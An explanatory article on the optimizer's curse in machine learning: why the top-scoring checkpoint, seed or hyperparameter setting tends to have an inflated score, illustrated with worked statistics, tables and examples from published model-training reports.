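# The optimizer's curse in choosing model checkpoints and hyperparameters by noisy scores

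## How models are chosen by their scores

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of an option chosen for its high estimate to turn out worse than that estimate. It can occur even when every estimate is right on average, because the highest one tends to be too high partly through luck. The idea comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose among options of uncertain value. It applies to machine learning because developers routinely train many versions of a model, score each with an imperfect test and keep the top scorer.

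A candidate is any option a developer chooses among. Its true quality is the average performance it would have, on the goal that matters, over all the cases it would meet. Nobody observes true quality directly, so the developer sees only a score. The evaluator is whatever produces that score.

### Where the candidates come from

Training changes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in many small steps, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and one at the end. Their runs lasted 249, 252 or 756 steps, so each run produced 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints to choose from. Across 75 runs, the median gap between a run's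 highest and lowest checkpoint scores was 3.5 percentage points. A gap that large makes the choice look important, though part of any such gap is luck in the scoring.

Developers can also merge checkpoints by averaging their weights into a new model. Merging takes very little compute compared with training, and each merge adds another candidate. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that benchmark scores fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next, so NVIDIA's developers made three merges at each point and selected the best. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) first picked a late checkpoint by its benchmark scores, then scored 22 merges against that checkpoint and kept it.

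Developers can also produce candidates by repeating a run with a different random seed. The seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights or the order of the examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. The Allen Institute for AI ran one training stage of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model twice. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that one run scored 66.8 on mathematics and 38.4 on code, while the other scored 65.4 and 39.3, so neither was better on both. The developers averaged the two models instead of choosing one, and the merged model scored 69.7 on mathematics and 39.7 on code.

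Developers also choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists those that every fine-tuning run requires, including the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), the batch size, the optimiser and the number of passes through the data. Trying a range of values is called a sweep. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a sweep of five learning rates for a 32-billion-parameter model. The fourth performed best, and the developers ran one more seed at that value. Running several seeds for each combination of settings multiplies the number of runs. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used five seeds per combination in one experiment on small synthetic tasks, which came to 120 runs. For each model and task, it reported the run with the highest accuracy on the task's hardest setting.

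Some settings are single coefficients. When developers train a model on preferences between pairs of answers, they usually penalise it for drifting away from the starting model, and a coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports average scores for one such method at several values of β. With three passes through the data and the same learning rate, β values of 2, 5, 10 and 15 gave scores of 46.8, 53.4, 55.2 and 55.7. A single pass with β at 5 gave 57.3, and the developers kept that combination for their smaller model. Among the three-pass runs, a β of 2 was clearly worse than the rest, but it would take statistics to judge whether the half-point difference between 10 and 15 is more than noise.

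Steering involves a coefficient too, but leaves the weights alone. Researchers average a model's internal activations over examples that show some behaviour, such as sycophancy, and subtract the average over examples that do not. The difference is a steering vector. They add it at one layer while the model runs, multiplied by a strength, and the choice of strength "remains largely heuristic", in the words of *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). So people try values and look at the scores. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, describe a full sweep of 22 layers by 5 strengths, or 110 candidates for each behaviour, with 50 validation examples to choose on. A score out of 50 can take only 51 values, so some of the 110 had to tie. (Their paper proposes a way to avoid most of the sweep.)

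### One selection rule

In *InfoMem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read a long document in chunks while keeping notes in a short memory, and then to answer a question from the notes alone. Training took 120 steps. They scored the current checkpoint on 128 validation questions every 2 steps, which gave about 60 candidates per run. They then kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, choosing the earlier one if there was a tie.

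The researchers had a good reason to choose among checkpoints instead of keeping the last one. They used reinforcement learning, which can go wrong partway through training. In two variants of their method, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, so the last checkpoint would have been a poor choice. They also fixed the selection rule before comparing methods on the final benchmarks. This is careful work by ordinary standards, but with 128 questions a single answer moves the score by 0.8 points, so one lucky answer can decide which of the 60 checkpoints is chosen.

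Han and colleagues trained on 512 examples, the training set. The 128 validation questions were the selection set, the items on which a developer scores candidates to choose one. The results in the paper come from four other benchmarks, with 100 to 500 questions each. These were held-out sets, meaning that they were not used for training or selection.

Papers tend to call a selection set "validation" or "development" data and a held-out set "test" data, but how the data is used matters more than its label. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tried five steering strengths on 300 test prompts and reported the best strength's score on the same prompts, so they served as a selection set despite being called test prompts. Selection and held-out sets can also overlap. The Olmo 3 developers guided their work on long documents with one benchmark suite, RULER, and kept another, HELMET, for the final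 check. They mention in a footnote that the two suites overlap somewhat, mostly in the easy parts.

### What produces the score

The simplest evaluator is a set of questions with known answers, where a program checks for a match. Many goals have no answer key, so developers need another way to judge responses. A reward model is trained on the preferences of people or another model to give each response a single score. A language model can also act as a judge and grade answers from written instructions. The judge in *From Geometry to Behavior* rated each response from 1 to 5 on the quality of its analogy, on fluency and on whether it addressed the question. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) used a judge to score steered answers from 0 to 100 on 100 questions that were not used to build the steering vector, and the researchers checked several hundred ratings by hand.

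Human raters, the remaining option, can also be imprecise. For *PAN 2* (2026), a system that simulates environments, reviewers compared three merged models in pairs, and the developers converted their preferences into ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. The released model came first, with leads of 17.7 and 28.3 points over the other two. But the 95% intervals for those leads ran from −34.1 to 90.8 and from −43.0 to 128.7. When the developers restricted the comparison to matched reviewers and cases, the order changed. They concluded that the study did not show which model people preferred.

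### Noise and bias

Every evaluator makes two kinds of error. Noise averages to zero over repeated measurement, while bias remains no matter how many items the developer scores.

The size of the noise is often easy to work out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population of possible questions. The score on the test is then an estimate of the score on the whole population. If each answer is right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's error, is

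√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. For a model that gets 72% on 500 questions, this is √(0.72 × 0.28/500), or about 0.020, which is 2 percentage points. A 95% interval would run from roughly 68% to 76%. Because n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions.

Checkpoints from one run often differ by less than 2 points. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and scores each on 500 questions with a standard error of 2 points. The standard error is then twice the spread in true quality that the developer wants to detect. Larger tests do not always help enough. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, notes that a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise even on a few thousand items.

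The formula assumes that questions are independent, but many reading tests ask several questions about the same passage. On one such test, DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the grouping, compared with 0.44 without. The formula is also unreliable for small tests. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives an absurd standard error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this type of error bar for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The selection sets of Han and colleagues and of Hundia and colleagues are both smaller than that.

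Some of the noise in a score comes from which questions happened to land in the test, and some from chance in the model's answers, since language models usually pick their words partly at random. Asking the same questions again and averaging the results reduces only the noise from the answers. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from zero to one. In that case, the randomness in the answers accounts for two thirds of the variance, and the developer can reduce the remaining third only by adding questions.

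Adding more questions does not reduce bias. *Tulu 3* mentions a common one, the preference of both people and models for longer responses. A judge with this bias will overrate a wordy checkpoint whether the test has 500 questions or 50,000. Bias can also arise when the evaluator measures something related to the goal instead of the goal itself. For example, developers who want correct answers often choose checkpoints by validation loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the reference answers. Chang and colleagues found that, across their 75 runs, choosing by loss gave models 0.76 points less accurate than keeping the last checkpoint. In 12 later runs, which used 1,024 validation questions to choose the checkpoint, choosing by loss was still 0.96 points worse.

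Checking an evaluator against people doesn't fully rule out bias. Han and colleagues used a language-model judge for two of their benchmarks, and a human annotator agreed with its verdicts 99.5% of the time on one and 96.8% on the other. We can't tell from these rates whether the remaining disagreements are random or lean towards one kind of answer, and only random ones would average out.

A bias that is the same for every candidate shifts all the scores equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. If the bias differs between candidates, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that "the winner is also selected on bias", because selection favours candidates whose errors most improve their scores.

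### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

The history of this problem begins with auctions. The oil company Arco once won every tract it bid on in a lease sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the company asked three employees, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, to prevent a repeat. They published their explanation in 1971. When several companies estimate how much oil lies under a tract, the highest bidder tends to be the one that overestimated most. A company's estimates can therefore be right on average across all the tracts it bids on and still be too high for the tracts it wins, a problem known as the winner's curse.

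*Decision System Engineering*, citing a review of the subject, reports that the winning bids in the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. Thaler (1988), who credits the three Arco engineers with the idea, suggests demonstrating it by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will probably be below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it. In classroom auctions of jars containing $8.00, the mean winning bid was $10.01.

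The same thing happens outside auctions, when one person compares options alone. *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) cites a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on apparent bias in the revenue estimates for capital investment projects. In 1984, Harrison and March wrote about postdecision surprise, the gap between what a decision-maker expected of the chosen option and what it delivers. Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which showed that people who take estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment even if the estimates are unbiased. The term has since spread to machine learning. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) credits Harrison and March as well as Smith and Winkler, and derives the same effect for systems that propose changes to themselves, measure each one and adopt the best.

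Goodhart's law, which is closely related to the optimizer's curse, holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people select for the measure. Selecting hard enough on a flawed score can both inflate the chosen model's score and make the model itself worse.

The optimizer's curse can occur without a bad decision. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, that the person choosing may be doing the best anyone could with the information, and that the mistake is then believing the winning estimate. For any model picked by its score, we can therefore ask both whether the reported score is accurate and whether the right candidate was chosen. The first is measured by the overstatement, which is the winner's score minus its true quality. The second is measured by selection regret, which is the true quality of the best available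 candidate minus that of the chosen one.

Whether the choice was right is a separate question from whether the winning score is accurate. If the 20 checkpoints were all equally good, any choice among them would be right, but the top score would still be too high on average. By contrast, Han and colleagues' benchmark results come from questions that had no influence on the choice, so the choosing did not inflate them, but a better checkpoint may well have been among the 59 or so they rejected.

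## Why the best score is too high

A checkpoint can score highest because it is good or because the test questions happened to suit it. A developer who keeps the top scorer is usually selecting for both quality and luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to new questions.

### The proof

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves this in a few lines. Call the candidate with the highest score the winner, and the candidate with the highest true quality the best. They may or may not be the same candidate. Whatever the scores turn out to be,

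winner's score − winner's quality ≥ winner's score − best's quality ≥ best's score − best's quality

The first inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true quality than the best, so the middle expression subtracts at least as much as the left-hand one. The second holds because no candidate has a higher score than the winner. The right-hand expression averages to zero over all the scores the evaluator could have produced, because the evaluator is unbiased and which candidate is best doesn't depend on the scores. The left-hand expression is the overstatement, so its average is zero or more.

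The winner's score tends to be too high even when every candidate's score is unbiased. Unbiased means that a fixed candidate's score is correct on average, but the winner can change from one set of scores to the next, and a candidate is more likely to win when noise has raised its score.

The proof doesn't require normal noise, equal noise or independent errors. It allows an average overstatement of exactly zero, but van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, shows that on average the top score exceeds even the true quality of the best candidate, unless every truly best candidate is certain to come top. This exception matters little in practice, because a developer who was that certain of the result would have no reason to run the test.

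The best result from a hyperparameter sweep of a new method can therefore beat an established baseline even if none of the settings really does, as van Hasselt points out. Van Hasselt cites an example from Varma and Simon, who tuned a classifier on an artificial problem where its true error rate was 50%. The best setting appeared to have an error rate of 41.7%.

### How large the effect is

Smith and Winkler started with three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate is unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who believes it will on average receive 0.85 standard deviations less than they expected.

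If three options are equally good and their estimates are independent, each with an even chance of being below the truth, the highest estimate is below the truth only when all three are. That happens one time in eight, so the highest estimate is too high seven times in eight. With 20 equally good options, it is too high in all but about one case in a million.

The average excess grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. Measured in standard deviations, it equals k(K), the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. No exact formula exists for the general case, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates numerically computed values for up to 200 draws. The upper bound √(2 ln K) shows why the growth is so slow,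 but it is too loose to replace the table. At K = 20 it gives 2.45, compared with the actual value of 1.87.

The average overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. If 20 checkpoints were equally good and each score had normal noise with a standard error of 2 points, the top score would be about 3.7 points too high on average. Van Hasselt also quotes an upper bound that holds for any noise distribution, which is 8.7 points for these 20 checkpoints.

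The overstatement is smaller when the options differ in true value, because a clearly better option needs less luck to win. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options whose true values are −D, 0 and +D, again with a standard deviation of 1 in each estimate. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their 2006 figures for the overstatement, but the 2006 probabilities of choosing the best option were already right.

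| D | Chance of choosing the best option | Overstatement, as first printed | Overstatement, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

At D = 1 the overstatement is therefore 0.54 standard deviations, well over twice the 0.22 first printed. The original numbers still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes. Anyone who relies on the original numbers will think the overstatement shrinks much faster than it does as options move apart.

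Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to a simulation error that they don't describe. The old figures are close to what one gets by mistakenly comparing the highest estimate with the true value of the best option instead of the chosen one. At D = 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.22, which is 0.22 above the best option's true value of 1. But the chosen option is the best one only 73% of the time, and its true value averages about 0.68, which is the corrected 0.54 below the highest estimate.

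The missing 0.32 is the selection regret. In general, the overstatement equals the top score minus the best candidate's true quality, plus the selection regret. Leaving out the regret makes the top score look more accurate than it is.

### Candidates of unknown quality

The examples so far used true values chosen in advance. A developer with 20 checkpoints doesn't know the true values, but may have a rough idea of how much they vary. The usual model treats each candidate's true quality as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus independent normal noise with standard deviation e, which is the same for every candidate.

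Variances of independent quantities add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The top score among K candidates is therefore above the average by

measured lead = k(K) × √(s² + e²)

on average. Some of this lead is real and some is luck. *How much do you believe your results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how to find the split. Measure both quality and score from the average, so that each has a mean of zero. With normal distributions, the expected quality of a candidate is its score multiplied by some constant, β. To find β, compute the average of quality times score in two ways. Since the score is quality plus independent noise, the average is s². Since expected quality is β times the score, the average is also β times the variance of the scores, or β(s² + e²). Setting the two equal gives

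β = s²/(s² + e²)

This is the reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. The developer picks the winner by looking only at scores, so the same constant applies to the winner:

true lead = measured lead × s²/(s² + e²)

The rest of the measured lead is the overstatement, which works out as k(K) × e²/√(s² + e²).

In the running example, the true accuracies of 20 checkpoints have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each score on 500 items has a standard error of 2 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24 points, and a reliability of 1/5. The winner's measured lead averages 1.87 × 2.24, or about 4.2 points. Its true lead averages a fifth of that, about 0.8 points, and the remaining 3.3 points are due to noise. If the average checkpoint has a true accuracy of 70%, the winner will typically score a little over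 74% but have a true accuracy a little under 71%.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) note in *Inference on Winners* that when an option is chosen for having the best score, conventional estimates are biased and conventional confidence intervals are unreliable. For the winning checkpoint, a standard 95% interval extends 3.9 points either side of the score. Under the normal model, this interval misses the true quality about a third of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

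The discount also applies to candidates that didn't win. In the post's example, quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, so the reliability is one half. A candidate that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2, whether or not 4 is the top score. Above-average scores are too high on average, below-average scores are too low, and the errors cancel over the whole group. The winner's score has the largest expected overestimate because it is the furthest above average.

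The model makes some strong assumptions. Checkpoints from one run often share errors, which tends to reduce the overstatement. Heavy-tailed noise or a biased evaluator can cause problems that the model doesn't account for.

### More items or more candidates

A developer can try to improve these numbers by scoring each checkpoint on more items or by producing more checkpoints, but the two changes have quite different effects. The table gives averages in percentage points. Its last column is the selection regret, which is the best checkpoint's true lead over the average checkpoint minus the winner's true lead. With 20 checkpoints, the best one's true lead is 1.87 × 1, or about 1.9 points.

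| Candidates | Items per candidate | Measured lead | True lead | Overstatement | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 500 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

Going from 500 to 8,000 items cuts the standard error from 2 points to 0.5 and raises the reliability from 0.2 to 0.8. The chosen checkpoint's true lead over the average doubles, and its score is too high by only 0.4 points. Its measured lead halves, so someone watching only the top score could think the result had got worse.

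Going from 20 to 100 candidates raises the top score by 1.4 points, but the chosen model is only 0.3 points better. The other 1.1 points are overstatement. Regret also grows, because the best of 100 checkpoints is better than the best of 20 and the evaluator is no better at finding it.

A fairer comparison of the two changes uses the same number of answers for each. Scoring 100 checkpoints on 500 items takes 50,000 answers, and so does scoring 20 checkpoints on 2,500 items. The second plan gives a true lead of 1.4 points, compared with 1.1 for the first, and its overstatement is about a quarter as large. It also requires 80 fewer checkpoints. Even the original plan spreads its 10,000 answers over slightly too many checkpoints. If the developer dropped ten checkpoints at random and scored the other ten on 1,000 items each, the true lead would rise slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89 points.

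These comparisons depend on the ratio of noise to true spread. If the checkpoints differed by 5 points instead of 1, 500 items would already give a reliability of 0.86, and looking for extra candidates would make more sense.

### How the excess builds up over a test

*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) describes another way the number of items matters. In its setup, K equally good models answer the same questions in the same order, and each model has a running total of how far its score is above or below what its true quality predicts. The highest final total is the number of correct answers by which the winner's score overstates its quality.

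They look at what each further question adds. Partway through the test, a developer could commit to the current leader or wait for one more question and then choose. Waiting raises the expected top total, because another model may overtake the leader. They call this expected rise the selection premium. It is greatest when all the models are level and drops to zero once the leader is too far ahead to be overtaken on a single question. The premiums for all the questions add up to exactly the expected overstatement of the winner's final score.

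With normal noise, the premium for question number i is proportional to √i − √(i − 1), which shrinks as the test goes on. The 26th question adds about a tenth as much as the first. The premiums for the first n questions add up to an amount proportional to √n, so the first fraction a of the questions produces a fraction √a of the total bias. For example, the first 1% of the test produces 10% of the bias, and the first quarter produces half. For other kinds of noise with finite variance, the rule holds approximately on long tests. The number of models and the correlations between them change the total bias but not these proportions.

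The "total" here is a count of answers, and developers usually report percentages. Take 20 equally good checkpoints with independent errors and a standard error of 2 points on 500 items:

| Items | Winner's excess, in correct answers | Winner's excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| 500 | 18.7 | 3.7 |
| 8,000 | 74.7 | 0.9 |

As the rule predicts, the number of surplus answers after 125 questions is already half the number after 500. But a developer who stopped at 125 would report a score twice as inflated, because half the surplus would be divided by a quarter of the questions. With more questions, the surplus due to luck grows more slowly than the number of questions, so the inflation shrinks.

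When models are equally good, the top scorer's surplus of correct answers keeps growing as questions are added, although the surplus per question goes to zero. This follows from De la Pena and colleagues' own formula, so their conclusion that growth in the bias effectively stops once a leader has emerged is too strong for this case. Their conclusion is better supported when the models differ in quality. The top score then exceeds the best model's true quality by no more than it would if the models were equal.

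### A wrong score and a wrong choice

Adding items lowered the overstatement and improved the choice, but some changes help one and hurt the other. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, call the inflated score "selection induced bias" and choosing a worse model because of noise "overfitting in model selection". They argue that an unbiased score is useful for judging one particular model but isn't needed to choose well, which only requires scores that put the models in roughly the right order.

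A biased evaluator can choose better checkpoints than an unbiased one and still overstate the winner's score by more. Suppose that in the running example a judge adds 5 points to every checkpoint's score but has a standard error of only 1 point. The added points don't affect the ranking, and the smaller standard error raises the reliability from 0.2 to 0.5. The winner's true lead is then 1.3 points, compared with 0.8 under the unbiased evaluator, but its score is too high by 6.3 points instead of 3.3. The developer should use this judge to choose the checkpoint but should not publish the score.

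Under the normal model with equal noise, no selection rule beats taking the top scorer. A candidate's expected true lead is a fixed fraction of its measured lead, so a higher score always means a higher expected quality. In the running example, the top score is probably more than 3 points too high, but every other checkpoint has a lower expected quality. Choosing the top scorer is clearly better on average than picking a checkpoint at random, which would give an average true lead of zero.

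That guarantee depends on treating all candidates as draws from one pool, which doesn't fit some searches. Piironen and Vehtari simulated a prediction problem with 100 possible input variables, only 15 of them relevant. Their search started with no variables and repeatedly added the one that improved the score most. One of the scores they used came from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. They ran the search on 50 simulated datasets at each of several dataset sizes.

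With only 100 training examples, cross-validation and several other scores led to models that predicted about as badly as the model with no variables, or worse. They did reasonably well only with 400 examples. Besides hiding the best of several similar candidates, noise could lead the search to keep adding irrelevant variables, because with 85 of them to try, some were likely to look helpful by chance at each step.

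### When some scores are noisier than others

The argument for choosing the top scorer also fails when the evaluator measures some candidates less precisely than others. The noisier scores spread out further, so they fill more of the top places, and the developer favours the candidates with the least reliable scores.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction to the subject, illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. The first box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each. To label each of these, the commenter rolled two 20-sided dice and added the difference to 45, which gave 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Anyone who trusts the labels will take the box marked 60 and get 45 coins, which is 15 fewer than the estimate and 5 fewer than the first box holds.

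Adding more candidates doesn't solve this problem. *How much do you believe your results* describes 2,000 hypothetical medical trials, each measuring the benefit of a different treatment. The true benefits have a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half of the trials and 3 in the other half, so the reliability is 0.5 for the precise trials and 0.1 for the noisy ones. If a health department promotes the ten treatments with the best results, all ten will come from the noisy trials. Their measured benefits would average over 8, but their true benefits would average about 0.8. The ten treatments with the best results in the precise trials would have a lower average measured benefit, under 4, but a higher average true benefit, about 1.9.

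The post concludes that a careful director could have skipped the noisy trials, because once the director discounts each result according to its reliability, a treatment from the noisy half has almost no chance of making the top ten.

*Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* reaches a similar result for a search over many points where the measurements are noisier in one region. Over 1,000 simulated searches, the chosen points formed two clusters, one close to the true maximum and the other far from it, in the noisy region, where some points scored too high by chance. Points in that region that scored too low by chance did not offset these errors, because the search selects only the highest score.

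Developers can easily create unequal noise by accident. Suppose they score most checkpoints on a quick test of 500 items but have already run one on 8,000. The average score is 70%, and the true spread is 1 point as before. The checkpoint with the long test scores 71.5%, and one with the quick test scores 73%. The long test has a reliability of 0.8, so the first checkpoint's expected true quality is 70 + 0.8 × 1.5, or 71.2%. The quick test has a reliability of 0.2, so the second checkpoint's is 70 + 0.2 × 3, or 70.6%. The developers should therefore keep the checkpoint with the lower score. Moving each score toward the average according to its reliability is called shrinkage. When the noise is unequal, shrinkage can change which checkpoint wins as well as the score to report.

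## Checkpoints, seeds and coefficients as candidates

The calculations so far treated the checkpoints' errors as independent, which would be right if each checkpoint were scored on a different test. But a developer normally scores all 20 on the same 500 items. If those items happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together and the order stays the same.

### Scoring on the same items

Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two candidates. Each error then splits into a part common to all candidates, with variance r × e², and an individual part, with variance (1 − r) × e². Only the individual part can change the ranking, so the noise that matters for the choice is

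e × √(1 − r)

This replaces e in the normal model. If r is 0.75 in the running example, the noise that affects the choice falls from 2 points to 1, and the reliability rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The table gives averages in percentage points for 20 checkpoints and 500 items.

| r | Noise that matters | Measured lead | True lead | Overstatement | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
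| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Scoring every checkpoint on the same 500 items, with errors correlated at r = 0.75, is as good for choosing among them as using 2,000 items with independent errors. A developer who draws a new random set of 500 items for each checkpoint loses this advantage.

The part of the error common to all 20 scores still affects the published score. Its standard deviation here is 2 × √0.75, or about 1.7 points. It averages to zero over all the tests the developer might have used, so it adds nothing to the expected overstatement. But with only one test, nobody can tell whether it raised or lowered the scores.

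Miller gives the matching formula for comparing two models on the same questions. If both scores have standard error e, their difference has a standard error of e × √(2(1 − r)). In the running example that is 2.8 points at r = 0 and 1.4 points at r = 0.75. At r = 0.5 the variance of the difference is half what it would be with independent errors. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third at that correlation, which looks like a slip, because the formula gives a half.)

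In practice, r depends on the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was about the same as the variance of one model's score. If the two scores are equally noisy, this means r is about 0.5.

Randomness in the answers lowers r, because two checkpoints can share the luck of getting easy questions but not the luck in answering them. In Miller's case, where luck in answering makes up two thirds of the variance, r cannot exceed one third even for two identical models. A developer can raise r by asking each question several times and averaging. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An analyst who ignores that both models faced the same problems needs a gap of 11 points for significance at the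 usual 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Checkpoints share the same errors only if they are tested under the same conditions. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). One model's score on AIME'24, a mathematics contest with 30 questions, differed by up to 8 points between clusters. Scoring half the checkpoints on one machine and half on another can therefore reintroduce differences that using the same questions would have cancelled.

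### Checkpoints from one run

Han and colleagues' memory model had about 60 checkpoints, one every 2 steps. Two steps of training change a model very little, so neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same true quality. If the 60 fall into ten groups of six near-identical models, the developer has only about ten distinct levels of quality to choose from. The best of ten independent candidates is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 2.3 for the best of 60.

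The luck in the answers, however, is new for every checkpoint. If each score has 1 point of individual noise, taking the highest of six near-identical checkpoints adds about 1.3 points to the score and nothing to the model. Saving checkpoints more often can therefore inflate the top score without giving the developer much more to choose from. The extra checkpoints are more useful for averaging. The mean of the six scores has only 0.4 points of noise, and it describes any of the six models about equally well. (This means averaging the scores, not merging the weights.)

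*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested score averaging on a related decision. Developers often train small models on several datasets and use their ranking to choose the dataset for a large model. The researchers trained models of several sizes on 25 datasets. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models ranked in the same order as the models with about a billion parameters. They call the share of pairs in the same order decision accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

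Their measure of noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the mean. This variation can be large. The accuracy of one model with a billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points in its last 30 checkpoints. Their measure of signal is the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models, also divided by the mean. Neither measure alone predicted decision accuracy well, but the ratio of signal to noise did, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks.

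Heineman and colleagues then replaced each final score with an average over the last few checkpoints. With small models of 60 million parameters, decision accuracy on the average of 30 tasks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%, which means about seven more of the 300 dataset pairs were ordered correctly. Results on single tasks were mixed. Decision accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but fell from 79.9% to 79.0% on SocialIQA. When the researchers compared partly trained models, a moving average of the scores predicted the final order better than a single checkpoint did at almost every stage.

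They got a much larger improvement by recording how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised decision accuracy from 51% to 90% when the small models had 150 million parameters. Models that small solve hardly any of the problems, so their accuracy is mostly noise, but the probabilities still separate better models from worse ones.

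A less noisy measure helps only if it ranks the candidates in roughly the same order as the goal does. Validation loss is less noisy, for example, but it was a poor guide in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

Variation between checkpoints also leaves out part of the noise. Wang points out that the scores on a training curve all come from the same questions, so the curve can't show how they would differ on other questions. If two checkpoints each gave the same answers every time, their scores would be steady, but one could still lead only because the test contains more of the questions that suit it.

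Averaging over checkpoints works well when randomness in the model's answers is the main source of noise. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software tasks. With one attempt per task, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about 2. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors. If all the noise had been independent between checkpoints, the gap would have been 3.8, so the errors at neighbouring checkpoints were close to independent in this case.

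Averaging can also hide a real change. In Han and colleagues' runs that collapsed partway through training, including scores from after the collapse would have lowered the averages for the last good checkpoints. The averaging window has to be short compared with the time over which the model changes.

### Choosing from the training log

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, avoid the validation set altogether. In reinforcement learning, the model answers training questions and receives a reward for each answer, so the training log already contains scores. Their rule has four steps:

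1. For each checkpoint, collect the training questions from the previous 100 steps.
2. Rank them by the model's uncertainty, measured by how little probability it gave on average to each word or word fragment of its own answers.
3. Keep the most uncertain few percent, and average the rewards on those questions.
4. Choose the checkpoint with the highest average.

The idea is that most checkpoints do well on easy questions, so hard ones separate them better. But the rule uses few questions. At 8 questions per step, a window holds 800, and the top 3% is 24 questions with 8 answers each. Each window also covers a different part of training, so the checkpoints are scored on different questions, and the error this adds doesn't cancel when they are compared.

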